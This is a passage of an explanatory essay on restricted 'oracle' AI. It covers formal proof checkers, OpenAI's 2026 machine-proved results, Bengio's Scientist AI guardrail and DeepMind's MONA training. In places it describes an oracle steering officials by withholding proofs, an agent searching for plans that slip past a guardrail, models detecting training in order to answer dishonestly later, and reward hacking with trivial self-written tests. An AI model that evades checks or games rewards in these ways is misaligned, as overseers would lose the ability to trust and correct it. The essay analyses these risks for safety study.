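Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. They write their published proofs in prose for other experts and skip any step the reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules.

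Suppose S(n) stands for the number after n, and two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

A formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then runs roughly as follows. Since 2 is S(1), 2 + 2 is 2 + S(1), which the second rule turns into S(2 + 1). Since 1 is S(0), the same rule turns 2 + 1 into S(2 + 0), and the first rule turns 2 + 0 into 2. The result is S(S(2)), the number two places after 2, which is 4. A program can check this by comparing each step with the rules, symbol by symbol. The check doesn't depend on what a number is or why anyone chose those steps.

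Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If ten moves were available at each step, a 100-line proof would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but the verifier would only have to check its 100 lines against the rules. Longer proofs take longer to check, but checking a line never requires insight.

A correct verifier has a miss rate of zero however long the oracle searches, so the oracle cannot select for invalid proofs that pass. If the verifier has a bug, an oracle that searches long enough might find it and use it to "prove" anything. The verifier should therefore be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly. They need to inspect it only once, whereas officials have to vet every new malaria programme.

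### What the oracle can still influence

The oracle can't make a correct verifier return 1 for a theorem that has no proof, but a 0 is much less informative. The theorem might be false, or true but impossible to prove from the axioms. The oracle might also have failed to find a proof, or found one and withheld it.

A hostile oracle can gain some influence by withholding proofs. It could encode a binary message through its choice of which theorems to prove, as it could with any series of short answers. A commenter on the page warns that an AI that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway".

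The same commenter compares the box to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition on a list. The ministry could describe a spraying timetable this way, with one variable for each combination of team, village and day. Officials could then build the timetable one variable at a time instead of letting the oracle write it. They would ask whether a timetable exists with the first variable set to "yes" and, if the verifier returned 0, whether one exists with it set to "no". They would then fix that variable and move on to the next.

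A problem with 1,000 variables would need at most 2,000 questions. If the oracle always proved whatever it could, the order of the questions alone would determine the timetable. But an oracle that withheld a proof at the first question could push officials towards "no" and, by doing this repeatedly, steer them to the timetable it preferred. That timetable would still meet every condition the ministry had listed, so any harm would have to come from something left off the list.

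### Bob's charge that the box is useless

Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that the box could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but says it would have put the research at Yudkowsky's institute ahead by perhaps a week or a month. His reason is that the researchers there seldom know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

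Alice's remedy is to let the oracle suggest theorems. It might, for example, outline a design for an AI and prove something about it. Bob worries that the design could contain some "deadly trick of decision theory" that lets the oracle take over. The proof would be valid and the verifier would correctly return 1, but the oracle would have chosen the design from a vast range of possibilities, so people would again have to judge a plan they did not write.

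The page ends with the demand, which Yudkowsky also made of Shah, that anyone proposing a restricted AI should explain concretely how they would use it to save the world. That is a very high standard for usefulness. Most of medicine would fail Bob's test, and so would a system that did two centuries of mathematics.

### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, it was doubtful whether AI could supply the proofs. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

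OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems the following February. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. One way around this is to have the model write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's axioms differ from those of ZF, but the checking works in much the same way. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of this method on open problems.

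By August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had produced new results on ten long-standing problems and written a Lean proof of each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Scientific American reported that experts had complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which proof checkers do not check for.

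In September, OpenAI announced a result on a more famous problem, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids and carries a $1 million prize. It said its model had proved that a solution can "blow up", meaning that it stops being well behaved after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

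On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, a machine had checked about 156 of them but not the other 216. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain issues and promised quick fixes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

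OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. It also revised another fourteen. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, who thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean.

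Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That would help readers judge how far to trust the published results. Suppose a model solves 300 problems, writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of 3,000 others, and the people screening its work miss 1% of the wrong ones. They would publish 30 wrong proofs among 330, or one in eleven, whereas a correct proof checker would reject all 30.

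Some of the written proofs are also very hard for people to check. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician wrote that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

These results undermine the charge that a proof oracle is useless, at least by any ordinary standard. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who produced the new result on the Riemann hypothesis would have won an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But Bob had already granted that the box could advance mathematics enormously. The results don't show that a theorem could protect anyone from a dangerous AI, and Bob would presumably still ask how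 such results save the world.

OpenAI's system is also much less restricted than Alice's. People read its proofs, and mathematicians value them in large part for their methods. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If thermite had destroyed that proof, mathematicians would have learned that a faster algorithm exists but not what it is.

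The model may be choosing its own theorems too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions it answered were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked about this. Nobody has suggested that anything dangerous is hidden in these questions, but if the mathematicians are right, OpenAI has already dropped the restriction that persuaded Bob the box might be safe.

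### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A verifier checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. The conventions of formal languages can make this surprisingly tricky.

For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose the ministry wants proof that a malaria programme will not run out of nets. It defines the spare nets as the number bought minus the number needed, using natural numbers, and asks for a proof that this is at least zero. If it buys 10,000 nets and needs 15,000, Lean calculates the difference as 0, so the statement is true. The oracle could therefore supply a valid proof even though the programme is 5,000 nets short.

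An official who knew Lean well might catch this, because the statement is only one line long. The method's main advantage for the person checking is that reading a statement usually takes much less work than reading its proof. But a statement can depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what it means. The official would also have to check that the proof added no axioms and left no gaps, which Lean allows authors to mark with the word "sorry".

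The best-documented mismatch comes from OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written paper with the Lean code that accompanied it. Lemma 8.6 of the paper limits how large a certain function and its derivatives can be, given the size of another function from which it is calculated. To control the first m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input:

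size of output, up to derivative m ≤ constant × size of input, up to derivative m + 4

The closest theorem in the Lean code needs one more:

size of output, up to derivative m ≤ constant × size of input, up to derivative m + 5

The statement in the code is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of the input. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms shrink roughly as an inverse cube in the paper and as an inverse fourth power in the code, and the faster decay requires the extra derivative. Verifying the weaker statement in Lean therefore does not prove the one in the paper. A pressure estimate also differs so much between the two versions that Bastounis and colleagues found the bounds hard to compare.

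They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to mathematicians who want to use Lemma 8.6 in their own work, because no machine has checked the version they will read.

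A smaller experiment shows how such mismatches can arise. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a flawed proof of it. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of the statement. A user who took that as approval of the original argument would have been mistaken. An AI translating OpenAI's manuscripts could likewise correct a sign error in the Lean version and leave the error in the manuscript.

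The chatbot's repair did no harm, but training could encourage the same habit with statements. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its work, and let it write the formal statement as well as the proof, it will earn more reward by choosing statements that are easier to prove. Some of those will be easier because they don't match the original request, like the one about spare nets. This would again be selection against the checker, who in this case is whoever compares the formal statement with the request.

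Another AI can help with that comparison. Bastounis and colleagues told a chatbot that they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, and in under four minutes it found the extra derivative and pointed to the relevant lines of code. But they had told it where to look, so this is weak evidence that it would have found the mismatch by itself.

The same difficulty affects whole theories. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that OpenAI confirmed its late October results in Lean. Even if those results include this proof, the physicists have good reason to be careful,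 because somebody has to decide whether the formal definition describes the theory physicists use.

### From theorems to plans

Software is the best case for extending proof beyond mathematics, because a program is itself a formal object. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The specification could be exact because it concerned things such as which program may read which part of the computer's memory.

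The proof assumed that the hardware worked as described. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a family of flaws in the design of common processors that let programs extract secrets from memory they should not be able to read. A proof about the code could not rule out attacks through processor behaviour that it did not describe.

A malaria programme contains some parts that resemble software and others that do not.

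| What the ministry wants proved | What the formal statement must include | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying teams can reach every village before the rains | Villages, roads, teams and working hours | Whether those figures are accurate |
| A spraying pump never exceeds the safe dose | The pump's software and a description of its parts | Whether the real pump matches the description |
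| The programme will cut deaths by a fifth | A model of how mosquitoes, people and the disease interact | Whether the model predicts what will happen |
| The programme will not cause serious harm | The same model, extended to everything the programme might affect, and a definition of serious harm | Whether the model and definition leave out anything people would object to |

The timetable is well suited to a proof oracle. The ministry could list 2,000 villages and 40 teams, and a simple program could quickly confirm that a proposed timetable reached every village. If a road on the list had washed away, the proof would still be valid, but one of the teams would be stuck. Officials could find out about the road with a phone call, but they have no similar way to discover what is missing from a definition of serious harm.

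*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes to supply the missing pieces. It combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect the world, with a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof, or a weaker guarantee such as a limit on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs guarantee facts about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or society accurate enough to turn these into strong guarantees about the world. In 2026, Bastounis and colleagues proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, so that a machine can translate it faithfully, is in general harder than determining whether an arbitrary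 program will ever halt. This rules out a method that works for every text, but a ministry can still settle the meaning of one specification by asking its officials. Dickson's objection is more serious for plans. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 *Guaranteed Safe AI* paper, has since proposed a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm instead of requiring a proof.

A search can also exploit errors in the world model. Suppose the model is accurate for 99.9% of possible programmes but badly underestimates deaths for the rest. Among a million programmes, 1,000 would look much better than they are. A planner searching for the programme with the lowest provable number of deaths would tend to choose one of those 1,000, and the verifier would correctly return 1.

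Entomologists could test the model before anyone relied on it, for instance by checking its forecasts against past spraying campaigns. These tests would be most informative about programmes like those the ministry had already tried. For a gene drive, entomologists would have to judge how far to trust the model where it had never been tested, and a valid proof would not help them do that.

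## Scientist AI: a predictor built to have no goals

In Bengio's guardrail, one AI estimates how likely a plan is to cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the plan if the estimate is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call the predictor Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, has developed the design since then.

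The 2025 paper names intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world as the three ingredients of agency, and argues that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way people fear. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it can affect the world only by reporting probabilities. Karnofsky also wanted a planner with no aims of its own, but he expected that leaving out the instruction to act would be enough. Bengio thinks goals can appear without anyone programming them, because developers train AI to imitate people and then reward it for answers people like. Most of his design therefore concerns training.

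### Weighing theories

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each made of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory counts for more if it is simple and fits the data:

weight of a theory ∝ prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Bengio and colleagues hope this will also keep out theories that contain a hidden agenda, since the agenda would take extra bits to describe without helping to explain anything.

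If the ministry asks whether deaths in the northern province will fall below 500 after early spraying, the answer is

P(answer | question) = sum over theories of weight × P(answer | question, theory)

Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks have to approximate both the weights and the sum. The world model can generate as many practice cases for the inference machine as the developers' computing power allows, much as the rules of Go let a program practise on games that nobody has played.

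### Training without a stake in the result

A chatbot is first trained to predict text written by people, including flattery, lies and pleas for their lives. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to convert the training data so that the system explains such text instead of imitating it. If a manufacturer's brochure states that its nets last five years, the data would record only that the brochure states this. Whether the nets really last that long would be an unknown that the system estimates from everything else it has learned. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would be recorded as facts. The paper specifies what the conversion must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

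The other requirement, "consequence-invariance", is that training may reward a predictor for matching what the fixed data imply, but never for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. This rules out some ordinary practices, such as releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often. That would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, like those of the oracle that learned from published company profits. Developers can add later events to the data for a future version, but only as observations to explain.

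A small example in the 2026 paper shows how much this could achieve. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the forecast has a limited influence on the direction. A predictor with a goal could steer the number to +5 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. If nothing in the data distinguishes left from right, a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images, so any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

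Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. The argument for a small R is that a harmful scheme would need many false answers that all fit together, and very few predictors would happen to give them. C should be small because training never rewards the scheme.

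This is a reasonable argument that a predictor won't scheme. It covers much less of what can go wrong when a predictor checks plans, because the paper excludes mistakes that are neither deceptive nor coordinated. One such mistake in checking a plan for a gene drive might be enough to cause serious harm.

### A guardrail with a 1% threshold

Suppose an AI agent now runs the ministry's malaria programme and proposes switching every spraying team to a new insecticide. Officials have defined harm as at least ten people going to hospital with poisoning within a year, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing it. The world model finds three theories that fit the evidence.

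| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insecticide breaks down before it reaches the wells | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It reaches shallow wells after heavy rain | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| It reaches most wells | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

The total is about 3.5%, so the software blocks the switch. A system that used only the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and approved the switch. Bengio and colleagues claim that averaging is the design's main safety advantage, since ordinary training often leaves a network confident in one explanation when several fit equally well.

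But nobody at the ministry has read the proposal. Officials chose the definition and the threshold, and the predictor assessed the proposal against them. The predictor is now the checker, so its miss rate is the one that matters, and that rate depends on things officials cannot see. If the world model had not generated the two theories about wells, the estimate would have been 0.1% and the agent would have changed the insecticide that afternoon.

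The definition can fail as well. If the insecticide kills every bee in the province, the guardrail will still approve it, because the definition counts only harm that puts people in hospital. The 2025 design tries to deal with vague definitions by estimating the chance that an action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. That would help if officials had written "serious harm", which could be read to include harm to bees, but not if the rule clearly left bees out.

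Bengio and colleagues call deciding what counts as a harmful event a "very difficult normative question" and do not try to settle it. They say a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but theirs need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and not the training. A flawed definition should therefore not give the predictor goals, but it could still lead the ministry's guardrail to let the agent harm the wells.

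Because small risks add up, the threshold also has to account for the number of actions. The guardrail would pass 300 actions that each carry an independent 0.9% risk of harm, and the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 93%.

The 2026 version compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It blocks an action when

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where p is the chance of harm if the action goes ahead, p₀ is the chance if it does not, and α is the threshold. This avoids blaming the agent for poisonings that would have happened anyway. However, the formula limits how far an action may multiply the odds, and the same multiple can mean very different amounts of harm. With α set to allow a doubling of the odds, an action could raise a risk of 0.01% to about 0.02%, or a risk of 30% to about 46%.

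The predictor's own answers have to pass the same test. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. But if the system withheld high figures and released low ones, a would-be poisoner could learn which procedures were promising from which questions it refused to answer.

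Heitzig suggests that the guardrail use a range of risk estimates instead of one. It could allow an action if the whole range fell below the threshold, block it if the whole range fell above, and otherwise refer it to a person. If reasonable starting assumptions put the insecticide's risk anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, the range would span the threshold and the proposal would go to an official. The hardest cases would therefore go to people, who may have no more information about the wells than the predictor has.

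### Agents that search for a way past

An agent whose plan the guardrail has blocked can propose another. Even if the predictor gives a falsely low estimate for only 1 harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submitted 5,000 different harmful plans would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. This is selection against the checker again, with a model as the checker instead of an official, and it can happen even if the agent intends no harm.

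The safety theorem does not cover the case where the agent selects plans whose harm an honest predictor underestimates. It concerns whether training selects for a predictor that underestimates harm. The 2026 paper leaves deliberately misleading queries to future work. LawZero expects some familiar tricks to fail, because its predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as an order. But a plan with a subtle fault contains no such trick. A limit on the number of rejections, like Bostrom's few vetoes, would help, but it would also stop agents that were making honest corrections.

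*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a related objection. Its theorems show that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to an AI more powerful than itself. Bengio and colleagues already require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. But the critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted AI, when a trusted one of similar ability would cost about as much to run.

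The 2025 paper answers that companies may build agents even if advised not to, and that a guardrail would then be better than nothing. This is a fair reason to build one, but the guardrail would have to keep up with every new agent, and developers might be tempted to keep using an old guardrail with a stronger agent because it had worked so far.

### Experiments so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety theorem, describes the theorem as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The first product may be quite different from the full design. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. The 2025 paper proposes building the early version by adapting an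 existing language model, and acknowledges that it would not be perfectly reliable. Because such a model would already have learned by imitating people, the arguments about training without goals would not apply to it.

LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment that bears on whether a model can tell that it is in training. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of language models while the models processed one sentence, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise. They then asked the models a multiple-choice question about which sentence had been disturbed. The models, which came from three families and had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, could all easily find the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training, a technique called dropout, so a model that detects this might recognise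 when it is being trained. A predictor with a hidden goal could then answer honestly while its developers were scoring it and dishonestly afterwards.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a paper from outside LawZero, describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent was about to file a public dispute with the platform when it consulted SafePred, a forecasting guardrail. SafePred returned a risk score of 0 and an instruction for the agent to generate its own safer next action. The agent concluded that it had now met all the conditions for filing, and went ahead with the dispute it had already drafted.

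The SafePred case shows how a correct forecast can mislead, though SafePred is not Scientist AI and a single case cannot show how often this happens. The agent took a score for predicted harm as confirmation that it had followed the procedure. Officials who saw "risk 0.1%" beside a malaria plan might make the same mistake and skip the checks that the guardrail does not perform.

### Asking a predictor for a plan

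People can still use a predictor without goals to plan how to reach their own. The ministry could ask for the chance that each of a million programmes would halve malaria deaths, then adopt the one with the highest figure. Even if every answer were honest, the highest figure would probably be an overestimate, because picking the highest of so many estimates favours those that err upward. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that requests for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking systems. Their remedies are the guardrail and hypothetical questions that assume the AI has no effect on the world.

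Officials could instead describe the result they want and ask what led to it. How strange the answer is depends on how much they demand. Suppose the ministry runs an ordinary programme in 99.9% of possible futures and falsifies its records in the other 0.1%.

| Fall in recorded deaths that officials specify | Chance with an ordinary programme | Chance with falsified records | Chance that falsified records explain the result |
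|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 50% | 98% |

The predictor describes the sort of programme the ministry would have run anyway if the target is modest, but correctly predicts that somebody probably cheated if the target is extreme. A person reading the answer would notice any mention of falsified records, but software that carried out whatever the answer described would falsify the records.

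That software could be a short program that asks the predictor which action would best serve a goal, carries the action out, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The 2025 paper warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, perhaps by accident. It proposes guardrails on questions as well as answers, security around the system, and laws, since technical measures alone would not be enough.

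LawZero accepts some agency. The 2026 paper puts any goals in separate code that people can inspect, and uses the predictor to block harmful steps. This is better than a goal hidden inside a neural network, because an auditor could read the code and find a goal such as reducing recorded deaths, though she could not tell from the code which plans the system would find. The paper's theorem does not cover the safety of such combined systems, and LawZero says it is now working on them.

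### Calibration with limited computers

When a calibrated predictor gives events a 1% chance, about 1% of them happen. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring Scientist AI closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it can make current systems better at deception. These probabilities would be correct only given the data and the starting assumptions, so more computing power cannot reveal how a gene drive spreads if nobody has collected the evidence.

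With limited computing, the network may miss good theories. The 2025 paper compares the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, since there might always be another peak somewhere unexplored. The developers can make the system consider every theory that human scientists have proposed. They can also estimate the error in each probability and lower the threshold to allow for it, so that a 1% limit might become 0.5%. The lower threshold works for small errors in a known theory, but the error estimate is unlikely to allow for a theory that nobody has thought of.

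The 2026 paper states the promise more exactly. At a level of 2%, for example, the predictor fails if it puts a risk below 1% when the full calculation would put it above 2%. With enough training, such failures become arbitrarily rare among the questions people ask in use. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the full calculation, and even then some overconfident answers may remain. This rarity also gives little protection when an agent chooses the questions, because its search for a plan that will be approved may lead it to the rare questions on which the predictor fails.

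So the reply to this objection only partly succeeds. A guardrail can be useful without perfect calibration. But "more computing makes it safer" holds only for a fixed set of questions, and more computing also lets the agent search through more plans.

### Predicting what a hostile AI would write

A predictor with no wish to deceive anyone can still produce a dangerous message by accurately predicting what someone else will write. Suppose the ministry asks it to write out the malaria plan that the world's best planners will publish in 2040. If a hostile AI is doing the planning by then, an accurate answer is that AI's plan, which may be intended to deceive.

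This is a more general form of the flaw that cousin_it found in Armstrong's contest, where a hostile AI could send messages back through a chain of forecasts. In the same discussion, Dai pointed out that a counterfactual oracle makes the attack harder. The oracle predicts a world in which its answer was erased, so a hostile AI in that world would have to spend effort there to gain control of the world where people read the answer. Whether the AI would do so depends on how it makes decisions. Dai also thought it "too categorical" to say that nobody should ever use such oracles, since the alternatives might be worse.

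Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed the problem at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They considered using language models as predictors and choosing the conditions so that the predicted author is a person and not a malign AI. For example, the ministry might specify that a team of epidemiologists wrote the plan in 2015. This approach has the problem shown in the table on falsified records. The more brilliant the plan officials ask for, the less likely epidemiologists in 2015 are to have written it, and the more weight the predictor must give to stranger explanations.

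Scientist AI avoids some of this by estimating whether a claim is true, for example that a programme will reduce deaths, rather than predicting what somebody would write about it. But Bengio and colleagues say that a good predictor of this kind could in principle also reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. A user could therefore generate a whole document one word at a time, including one that a hostile author would write. The guardrail would have to recognise that document as dangerous even if its author wrote it to look harmless.

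Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed an oracle that never considers the effects of its answers. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and report its best guess. Byrnes argues that it could not deceive or manipulate anyone, because that requires predicting how people will react. He regards building one as an open problem. Scientist AI can predict how people will react to its answers, and its design relies on training to give it no reason to exploit that ability.

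Byrnes's oracle would be less likely to plot, but it could not check its own answers, because that requires predicting what people will do with them. It would not solve the problem of hostile text either. If somebody asked it for the plan of 2040, it would not consider the plan's effect on the ministry, but the plan's author might have designed it mainly for that effect.

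## Training on approved steps: the MONA experiments

Scientist AI's guardrail inspects the plans of an agent that has already been trained. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried changing the training instead. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), rewards each step immediately, partly according to whether an overseer thinks the step will be useful later. A step gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

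The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, but multi-step hacks need at least two steps that work only in combination, so an overseer who examines each step separately may find nothing wrong.

Christiano proposed the precursor to this method in 2014, which he called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves were more likely to win. Its ability is therefore limited by the overseer's judgement as well as its own. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to be milder. If the overseer rated actions carelessly,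 the agent would do careless work, but it would not pursue a flawed goal against her wishes. His 2015 exchange with Yudkowsky about predicted approval concerned a similar idea.

### How the two methods credit a step

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the first step that maximises

r₁ + expected value of (γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ is the reward for the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with A₁, the overseer's approval of the first step:

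r₁ + A₁

Suppose the ministry's agent first decides how to count malaria deaths, then runs a programme and is rewarded by the fall in recorded deaths. It could count all deaths, including those at home, or only those that a clinic has confirmed with a test. With the full count, its best programme would cut recorded deaths by 40%. With the clinic count, it could cut them by 90% by discouraging testing. Officials don't foresee this, but they slightly prefer the full count because it seems more thorough. The table assumes that ordinary training also uses the officials' ratings, that later rewards aren't discounted, and that choosing a count earns no immediate reward.

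| First step | Officials' approval | Reward for the second step | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all deaths | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Count only deaths confirmed by a clinic | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the clinic count, while MONA favours the full count. For ordinary training to favour the full count, officials would have to rate the clinic count more than 0.5 lower, and they would have little reason to do that unless they had detected the scheme. Under MONA, they only have to rate the full count higher by any amount.

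Farquhar and colleagues also use a simple causal diagram to prove that, when choosing a step, a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

### Three environments

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short Python problems. It first wrote ten tests for its own solution. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to judge whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model being trained then wrote the code and earned up to one point, depending on the share of its own tests the code passed. The setup imitates work that people can evaluate only with the AI's help.

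After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted code that returned any list unchanged. Leaving out the sort made the code eight characters shorter, which gained 0.016 points because the scoring penalised length. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward over ten runs, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

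Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubted that this result would carry over to other cases. He argued that trivial tests are correct, so an overseer who checked only correctness should rate them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would not steer the agent away from them. David Lindner, one of the researchers, answered that nothing would push the agent towards trivial tests either, and that the rating model seemed to rate thorough tests higher even though its instructions did not mention thoroughness. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness. If officials in the malaria example rated both counts equally, the agent's choice under MONA would likewise depend on its existing habits.

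The second environment concerned loans. An agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. The researchers wrote the data so that the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitoring model penalised any summary that alluded to it. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

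0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

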